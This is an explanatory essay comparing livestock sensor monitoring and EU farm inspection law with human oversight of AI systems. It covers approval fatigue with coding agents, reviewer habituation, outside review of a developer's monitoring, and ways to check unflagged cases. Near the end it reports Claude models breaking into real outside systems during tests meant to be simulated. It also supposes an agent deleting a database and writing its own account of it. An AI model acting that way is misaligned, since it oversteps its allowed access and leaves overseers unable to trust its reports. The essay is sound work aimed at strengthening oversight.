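| B, with dairy cows and pigs on several sites | Ventilation in an overcrowded pig barn | His newborn child was seriously ill | A passer-by called the police |
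| C, with pigs on three sites and two employees | Software in a feeding machine | He had expanded and was short of money, and the supplier would not fix the fault unpaid | The police found dead pigs while he was away for the weekend with his family |

Each of these men already knew that something was broken, so an alarm would have added little. B left pigs in a barn without working ventilation and reasoned that carrying out the dead ones would not bring them back to life. He had three employees but was ashamed to ask them for help. A had asked a friend for help once and felt he ought to manage without asking again. In the two cases where Andrade identifies who raised the alarm, an outsider had happened to see the animals.

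C's case also shows that software can make breakdowns harder for a farmer to fix. "Had it been mechanical, we could have glued it together," he told Anneberg. Instead he waited for a company that had no time for him. When farmers can't repair a system themselves, they and their animals depend on the supplier's staff.

Tuyttens and colleagues write that *Farmers under pressure* (Andrade and Anneberg, 2014) identified technology breakdown as a risk factor for neglect, but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. The finding comes from the study's interviews, while its statistical analysis links convictions to money trouble, divorce and psychiatric problems. In the 2012 analysis, which followed the same farmers from year to year, the odds of a serious conviction about doubled when a farmer had personal debts and were nearly four times as high if he had another conviction within the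 past five years. The registers did not record equipment breakdowns, and Anneberg did not interview a comparison group of farmers who repaired failed ventilation the same day.

The interviews suggest that a fault can become a disaster when it hits a farmer who is already short of money, time or people, as it did in all three cases. Such cases are rare. Danish courts convict about one farmer in 2,000 of serious animal-welfare offences each year, although this figure leaves out cases that nobody discovers. Andrade proposes that a task force of technical and psychological specialists examine each serious case and record the farmer's account. These investigations could also establish whether an alarm sounded and who heard it, which matters to anyone designing alarms.

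### What the law makes people do

European law does not leave the decision to look entirely to the farmer. Directive 98/58/EC, which sets minimum rules for farm animals of all kinds, contains three duties that bear on automated barns:

- Keepers must inspect animals whose welfare depends on frequent human attention at least once a day.
- They must also inspect, at least once a day, all automated or mechanical equipment essential to the animals' health and well-being. If they can't repair a defect immediately, they have to protect the animals in the meantime.
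- Where the animals depend on artificial ventilation, there must be a backup system that guarantees enough fresh air, and an alarm that warns of a breakdown. Keepers must test the alarm regularly.

The last two duties deal with breakdowns. A daily check of the fans doesn't protect birds if the fans stop an hour later, so ventilation also needs an alarm and a backup. Only the first duty covers a working system that misses a suffering animal, because it requires the keeper to look whether or not anything seems wrong.

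The 1998 directive does not say whether a health-monitoring system counts as essential equipment. It probably doesn't on a farm where staff still walk the pens every day. But where they have stopped doing so and examine only flagged cows, the animals' health depends on the system, and the keeper should arguably check every day that each tag is sending data.

Directive 2007/43/EC requires keepers to inspect broiler chickens at least twice a day, and another directive requires the same for housed calves. Dairy cows, which wear most of the sensors discussed so far, have no EU directive of their own, so the general rule of one inspection a day applies to them.

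### Does watching a screen count?

The general directive requires keepers to inspect their animals but doesn't say where they must do it from. The rules for calves and laying hens are a little more specific, since they require the owner or the person responsible to inspect the animals. An empty alert list would not satisfy them, because no person has looked at the animals. Someone who watches the animals through a camera has a better argument for having complied. But the general directive also requires enough light to inspect the animals thoroughly at any time, and England's regulations require a thorough daily inspection to check on their well-being. Both requirements seem to call for a close look. Still, a farmer who spends ten minutes moving a good camera over a pen of calves may well see more than one who glances in from the doorway.

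A camera can't smell ammonia or feel wet litter underfoot. On a screen, a broiler that can hardly walk looks much like the resting birds around it, and the difference shows when a person walks through and the others get up. The broiler directive also requires keepers to treat or cull at once any bird that is likely to suffer because it is badly injured or has trouble walking, and somebody has to be in the barn to do that. A remote check can reasonably add to the two daily visits to broilers, but it is a poor replacement for either.

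Remote monitoring fits the law best for animals that do not depend on frequent human attention, such as sheep on a hill. The general directive requires only that these animals be inspected often enough to avoid suffering. With tracking collars, a shepherd can see which end of the mountain to visit first. Without them, the sheep would often go unobserved that day.

### Inspecting 20,000 birds

The broiler directive says that keepers must inspect all the chickens, but in a large barn nobody can do this bird by bird. If the barn of 20,000 is 100 metres long and 13 metres wide, a person who walks its length three times passes within a little over two metres of every bird. At a slow pace this takes ten minutes, or 0.03 seconds per bird. Even an hour's visit would allow less than a fifth of a second per bird. By comparison, the quick checks of fresh cows in California took a median of 13.8 seconds.

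In practice, therefore, the person inspects the flock for exceptions, such as a bird that stays down when its neighbours move or an area that the birds avoid. If 200 birds are lame, a careful walker will meet many of them, but a single dying bird in the middle of a dense group is easy to miss.

The exceptions are also common enough to become routine. At least six billion chickens a year go to slaughter in the EU, most of them at five or six weeks old, according to the advocacy organisation Animal Law Europe's *A Lifetime of Suffering*. By then they weigh around 2.5 kg, and growing that fast causes lameness and heart disease. The directive allows the highest stocking density only in barns where mortality in earlier flocks stayed below 1 percent plus 0.06 percent for each day of age. For birds slaughtered at 42 days the limit is about 3.5 percent, or 700 birds in a barn of 20,000. That averages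 17 a day, so a worker on such a farm could pick up a dozen dead birds in a morning without cause for concern.

Sensors may be better than people at detecting that the whole flock is eating less or has shifted to one side of the barn, because such changes are gradual and spread over thousands of birds. But walking the barn is still the only way to find a particular bird that can't reach the water, and to end its suffering. A farm that cut its visits because its flock data looked good would miss some of these birds.

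### Who checks that anybody looked?

Inspection is the duty in the general directive that guards against a silent system, and it is the hardest of the three duties to enforce because a skipped inspection leaves almost no trace. An official can see whether a barn has a ventilation alarm and ask the farmer to set it off, but can't see whether anyone walked through the barn last Tuesday.

Authorities rely on indirect evidence instead. Member states must carry out inspections and report on them, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive. Keepers must record the deaths they find at each inspection and retain the records for at least three years. For broiler barns stocked above the basic limit of 33 kg per square metre, the flock's mortality figures go with it to the slaughterhouse, where official vets check the carcasses for signs of poor welfare. Subsidies add some pressure,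 since farmers must comply with the directive to receive direct payments under the EU's farm policy, as Pastorelli and colleagues explain. These checks can reveal that a flock did badly, sometimes weeks after a person in the barn could have helped.

One way to try to close the gap is to monitor the farmer more. A phone or door sensor could record when somebody enters the barn, but it would show only that a person was there, and it would add to a burden that some farmers already resent. Official inspections came up as a problem in four of the seven Danish interviews. One man, fined 10,000 kroner after a vet found shoulder sores on his pigs, described the visit as humiliating, although he admitted that she had given him a push. Farmer C could not understand why inspectors cared whether he had hung up wooden blocks for his pigs. Andrade argues that more inspections and more technical and financial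 advice are not enough for recently convicted farmers, and that authorities should also help them and their families cope with the disapproval of people around them and improve their social circumstances. This argument fits cases in which the farmers already knew what was wrong.

Other people in the barn may do as much as the law to keep someone looking. The vet who found farmer A's pigs had come on a routine monthly visit. A farm with fewer workers, whose vet advises it from data sent over the internet, has fewer chances of such a discovery.

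### The EU's revision, as of early December 2026

The European Union is now rewriting some of these rules. In its *EU strategy on livestock* (2026), published in July, the European Commission promises a proposal on laying hens and broilers by the end of the year and one on pigs by the middle of 2027. The first is to phase out cages, end the routine killing of male chicks, set equivalent requirements for imports and introduce "practical on-farm welfare indicators". The strategy also supports sensors, early-warning tools and precision livestock farming, but it covers them alongside robotics and big data in the chapter on resilience, while the indicators are in the chapter on sustainability. How far these tools will supply the indicators matters for inspection, because indicators that a camera can record would be cheaper to collect than those that need a trained person in the barn.

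A separate plan in the strategy points towards judging farms by measured results. The Commission is developing a voluntary "sustainability compass" that farmers can use to assess their own performance, and expects it to help move gradually away from an approach based on requirements. Judging by results is sensible when the indicators are good, but a daily inspection is a requirement, and it is valuable partly because it finds things no indicator covers. If the same thinking spread to the welfare directives, a farmer with good figures might argue that daily inspections were no longer needed.

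After nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, the Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023 but did not deliver one. *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (Økologisk Nu, 2026) reports that the EU's General Court ruled on 25 November 2026 that the Commission had to give the public a new timetable. The ruling does not ban any cages. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that the hen and broiler proposal should appear on 9 December, and describes a leaked draft that may still change. The draft would give existing cage farms 12 years to convert, so the last cages could go in 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028.

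The end of cages will change how workers inspect hens. About 135 million hens, a third of the EU flock, lived in cages in 2025. Caged hens stay in small groups in fixed places, and current law requires tiered cages to allow inspection of every level. Loose hens can move about, perch out of sight or crowd together, so they will be harder to check one by one, much as broilers are. Sensor companies will presumably try to sell to egg farmers who have to build new barns anyway, and the rules on indicators and inspection will influence what those farmers buy.

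The British government has proposed ending the use of cages by January 2032, eight years before the EU might, though FarmingUK notes that neither plan is final. British farms still have the inspection, backup and alarm duties that came from the 1998 directive, but EU amendments made since the end of 2020 do not apply there. If the EU decides how far sensors may count towards these duties, the British rules will stay the same until Britain's own governments change them.

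## What do the farm findings imply for human oversight of AI systems elsewhere?

Many plans for controlling AI systems depend, like the rules on inspecting animals, on a person noticing when something goes wrong. Such a plan rests on a chain of events. Harm occurs, the system registers it and tells a person, and that person looks, recognises the harm and acts. The farm studies bear on every link after the first:

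- **The system registers the harm.** An ear tag on a German dairy flagged 71 percent of the cows that fell ill after calving, and few products look for lameness at all.
- **It tells a person.** Lost connections and dead tags can stop an alert from reaching anyone, although the farm studies measured this link least.
- **The person looks.** Farmers on four Kentucky dairies went to see the cow after 21 percent of alerts.
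- **The person recognises the harm.** Farmers in England and Wales thought 6.9 percent of their cows were lame when researchers counted 36 percent.
- **The person acts.** Three Danish farmers knew that their equipment had failed and still left their animals to suffer.

Losses at each step compound. If each of the five steps works 80 percent of the time, people deal with only 33 of every 100 harms, and perfecting one step raises that to 41. Adding a second route that doesn't start with the system helps more. If somebody also looks around without being prompted and deals with 30 percent of the cases the chain missed, the total rises to 53. The real gain would usually be smaller, because both routes tend to miss the same hard cases. But staff in the Cornell examination trial did find sick cows by eye that had no alert, and an oversight plan that consists only of the chain would miss such cases.

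### Two ways to write oversight into law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The Act's list of these fields does not include livestock monitoring.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

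None of these obligations apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

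European farm law requires keepers to have enough light to inspect their animals at any time, and separately requires them to inspect the animals at least once a day. Article 14 of the EU AI Act resembles the lighting rule because it ensures that a person could look. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, but it does not set how often they should look or require them to examine cases that the system passed over.

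Article 14 comes closest to requiring a human check in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even this rule covers only people the system picked out, so those it wrongly missed get no second check.

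A rule that an AI system must allow human oversight is easier to enforce than a rule that people must carry it out, because an official can test a stop button. But people may not use the oversight a system allows. The Kentucky farmers were free to look at any flagged cow, yet one of the four farms checked about 2 percent of its alerts.

The clause on automation bias has a similar weakness. It concerns reliance on output, while a farmer who trusts an empty alert list is relying on the absence of alerts. It also treats awareness as the remedy, although people can know about a habit and keep it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for countering the bias. The developer has to make awareness possible, but the habit forms at the organisation that bought the system, which also decides how many cases each person must review.

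### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that it can. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

His first claim is that people can't do what these policies require of them. They defer to automated systems, making errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow advice that other evidence contradicts. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be right three times as often as they actually were. When people do overrule a system, they often do so badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions detained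 defendants despite recommendations to release them, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score.

Green also concludes from this that requiring oversight legitimises systems governments should not use, because it reassures the public without fixing the systems' flaws. When critics worried that a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, would dictate decisions, the county answered that supervisors had full discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on similar grounds. Blame for errors can then fall on front-line staff instead of the vendor or the agency. Farmer C in Denmark was in a similar position, as he faced the welfare case after his supplier refused to repair the feeding software for free.

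The first claim may be too broad. Green mentions an evaluation in which the Allegheny staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and in the Colorado trial people working with alerts did better than people working without them. An important difference is whether the overseer has evidence of their own. A stockperson can take a cow's temperature and learn within minutes whether the alert was right. A judge with a risk score has no such test, and never finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. Green's pessimism is most convincing for decisions like the judge's.

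Another reply, that a fallible check is better than none, would apply only if he wanted to remove people and leave the algorithm in charge. He wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. A stronger objection is that such evidence is hard to gather. A sound test of whether alerts erode stockpeople's skill would need about 72 farms and two years, and would cover only one skill in one industry. A strict standard would keep out bad systems but also delay some that help.

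The legitimising effect is difficult to prove. Green shows that officials and courts cited human discretion when they defended these tools, which fits his argument but doesn't establish that they would have given up the tools without that discretion.

### Alarms for older people

Care of older people is closer to farming than court work is, because it also uses sensors and alarms in place of somebody being in the room. In *Inability to get up after falling* (2008), Fleming and Brayne followed 110 people aged over 90 in Cambridge for a year. Sixty-six fell, and 20 of those lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Call alarms were widely available, but in most of these long waits the person did not use one. People with severe cognitive impairment had more trouble getting up and were more likely to lie there for a long time, so an alarm that the person in trouble has to set off works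 worst for some of those who need it most.

Automatic sensors remove that dependence, but the later steps remain. A hospital bed alarm sounds when a patient starts to get up, but a nurse still has to reach the bed before the patient falls. *Effects of an intervention to increase bed alarm use to prevent falls in hospitalized patients* (Shorr, Chandler and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in 16 nursing units at a US hospital, which cared for more than 27,000 patients. Researchers encouraged the use of bed alarms on randomly chosen units. Staff on those units used the alarms about 36 times as much as staff on the others, but falls did not become less common.

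Telecare links sensors in people's homes, such as fall detectors, to a monitoring centre. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in England with 2,600 people who had social care needs. Over a year, 46.8 percent of the telecare group and 49.2 percent of the group without it went into hospital, a difference that could be due to chance. Hospital admission is a crude measure, and telecare may have comforted people or their families without reducing admissions. Because the trial compared telecare with ordinary care, it does not show what happens when a council installs sensors and then cuts home visits, the case most like a farm that buys collars and drops its walk-throughs.

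### People supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision, and they record what their users approve. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and it warned of "approval fatigue". In August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

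A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful user would also approve most commands if most were harmless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, so they were willing to object to larger decisions. But many had tired of approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them.

Anthropic then ran a better test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. They refused about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

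| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a backup to the software. They caught six of the 116 commands that it let through, or about 5 percent (bottom left of the table). The Cornell staff did far better as a backup, perhaps because walking through a pen gave them information that the collars lacked, while the testers read the same text as the software.

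The comparison favours the product that Anthropic was promoting. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups' tasks may have differed too.

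Reviewers' habits also change over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. People also wrote 22 percent fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

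Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good. Over the same months, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers had grown used to agents in particular, but the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved. Their best evidence for habituation is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They had no measure of defects in the approved code, so they can't tell justified trust from complacency. The same uncertainty applies to the Kentucky farmers, who increasingly gave no response to alerts as the year went on.

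Experienced users may also supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Interrupting without being asked is the closest equivalent in software to unprompted observation. But the counts don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, and users who no longer approve steps can only stop one by interrupting.

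Supervisors can check an AI's work carefully and still lose their independent judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour on questions with more than one reasonable answer, and the analysts took that option 86 percent of the time. Because the assignment was random, the merits of the options can't explain the agreement. If there had been two options each time, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time.

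### Outsiders who check the monitoring

If users seldom catch an agent's mistakes, the developer's own monitoring matters more, and outsiders need a way to test the developer's claims about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models, mostly with automated checks that run after the model has acted, though some block actions beforehand.

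The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version could not have reached that judgement.

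Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. The gap between farmers' and observers' counts of lame cows suggests that a veterinarian who visits a barn and scores the cows can judge their condition better than one who reads the farmer's account.

Even when outside evaluators get deeper access, readers may be unable to check their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of AI research and not monitoring, Anthropic gave the evaluators much more access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can know that evidence is missing but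 still can't check it. In September, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish figures on how well people oversee its AI agents and to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify them.

Outside scrutiny has already exposed one gap in Anthropic's own searches. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three incidents. While assembling files for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a simple scan over about 481 million transcripts and had a model read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.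 This found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring about cases that resemble the known ones, but an incident with none of the signs the scan looked for could remain undiscovered among the roughly 98 percent of transcripts it did not flag.

### Where the comparison with farms fails

Farmers usually profit when their animals are healthy, yet they still overlook most lameness. Some organisations that use AI have less incentive to notice harm to the people affected, or even an incentive to ignore it. A welfare office that wrongly refuses a claim saves money, at least until someone appeals. Follow-up is poor on farms, where the owner's interests mostly match the animal's, so it may be worse in settings where interests conflict.

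Sensors also control very little. A collar may flag a sick cow, but it didn't make her ill, and people decide how to treat her. An AI agent that deletes a database has caused the harm itself, and it may also have written the account its user reads. The farm evidence is of little use for judging oversight of a system that both causes harm and reports on it. Automatic milking and computer-controlled ventilation are closer comparisons because those machines act, but they don't give people arguments for what they do. Advice from an agent, which the analysts followed 86 percent of the time, is a different kind of influence from a red mark on a list of cows.

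A farmer usually has hours or days to respond to a sick cow, while an AI agent can run a destructive command in a second. That favours blocking dangerous actions in advance over alerting someone afterwards, and the automated check was clearly better than people at this. Farming has one parallel, the rule that barns relying on artificial ventilation must have a backup as well as an alarm.

Unlike animals, people can complain, which makes oversight easier when, for example, a customer notices a wrong charge. This helps much less when someone has dementia or never learns that software ranked their job application last. Like cows, these people depend on somebody else noticing the problem.

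### Measures that follow from the evidence

Checking a random sample of unflagged cases would address the most consistent weakness in the farm studies. In the earlier example based on the German ear tag, about one in five unflagged cows was ill, so a vet who examined ten of them at random would find about two ill cows. Reviewers could likewise sample benefit claims that software approved or refused without flagging them, or AI agent sessions that triggered no warning.

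Such checks can rule out common failures but not rare ones. If a reviewer looks at 300 random unflagged cases and finds no harm, the rate of harm among unflagged cases is probably below 1 percent, since at 1 percent a sample of 300 would include no harmful cases only about one time in 20. A system that leaves 100,000 cases unflagged could still be missing nearly 1,000 harmful ones. For rare and serious harms, reviewers also need a targeted search, like Anthropic's scan.

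The organisation should also publish an estimate of missed cases along with its count of detected ones. The count alone doesn't include what the system overlooks, as on a farm that examines only flagged cows. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it went back to transcripts that its first search had left out. Someone outside the organisation should review the estimate, since developers benefit from a low figure.

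Evidence from both fields supports limiting alerts, although the farm result is weak by itself. The Kentucky farmers checked more on days with fewer alerts, and the software testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up. Auto mode uses a version of this idea by handling routine actions itself and returning to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A limit makes the system miss more, so random checks should measure how much more. A manager could set the limit at the number of cases one person can properly examine in a day and add staff if important alerts exceed it.

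Protected contact time means hours with the people affected that managers can't reassign when software saves labour. On farms, cows get some of the hours a milking robot saves only if the farmer decides to spend them on the herd. In home care, protected time could mean a minimum number of visits that installing a sensor does not reduce. Visits matter partly because they help detect problems and partly because they provide company, which a fall detector can't. The evidence for a particular number of hours is weak, because farm studies link animals' fear more firmly to the quality of contact than to its length.

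Periodic unaided tests would show whether overseers could still do the job alone, which the conflicting colonoscopy studies leave uncertain. An organisation can test its staff by withholding the system's output on some cases with known answers, or by planting a harmful case, as in the experiment with testers. The tests should be unannounced and scored on false alarms as well as misses. Managers also need to respond to poor scores by cutting workloads or changing the task, or the tests will become another way to blame the overseers.

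Finally, those affected need a way to complain that doesn't run through the system. In the Danish cases, a vet and a passer-by reported the animals. People can often speak for themselves, but relatives, neighbours and staff must be able to complain too, because some people don't call for help, like the nonagenarians who lay on the floor without using their alarms. Complaints aren't enough on their own. Green points out that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may lack the knowledge or means to use it. An office that receives no complaints therefore has the same reason to carry out random checks as a farmer with an empty alert list.
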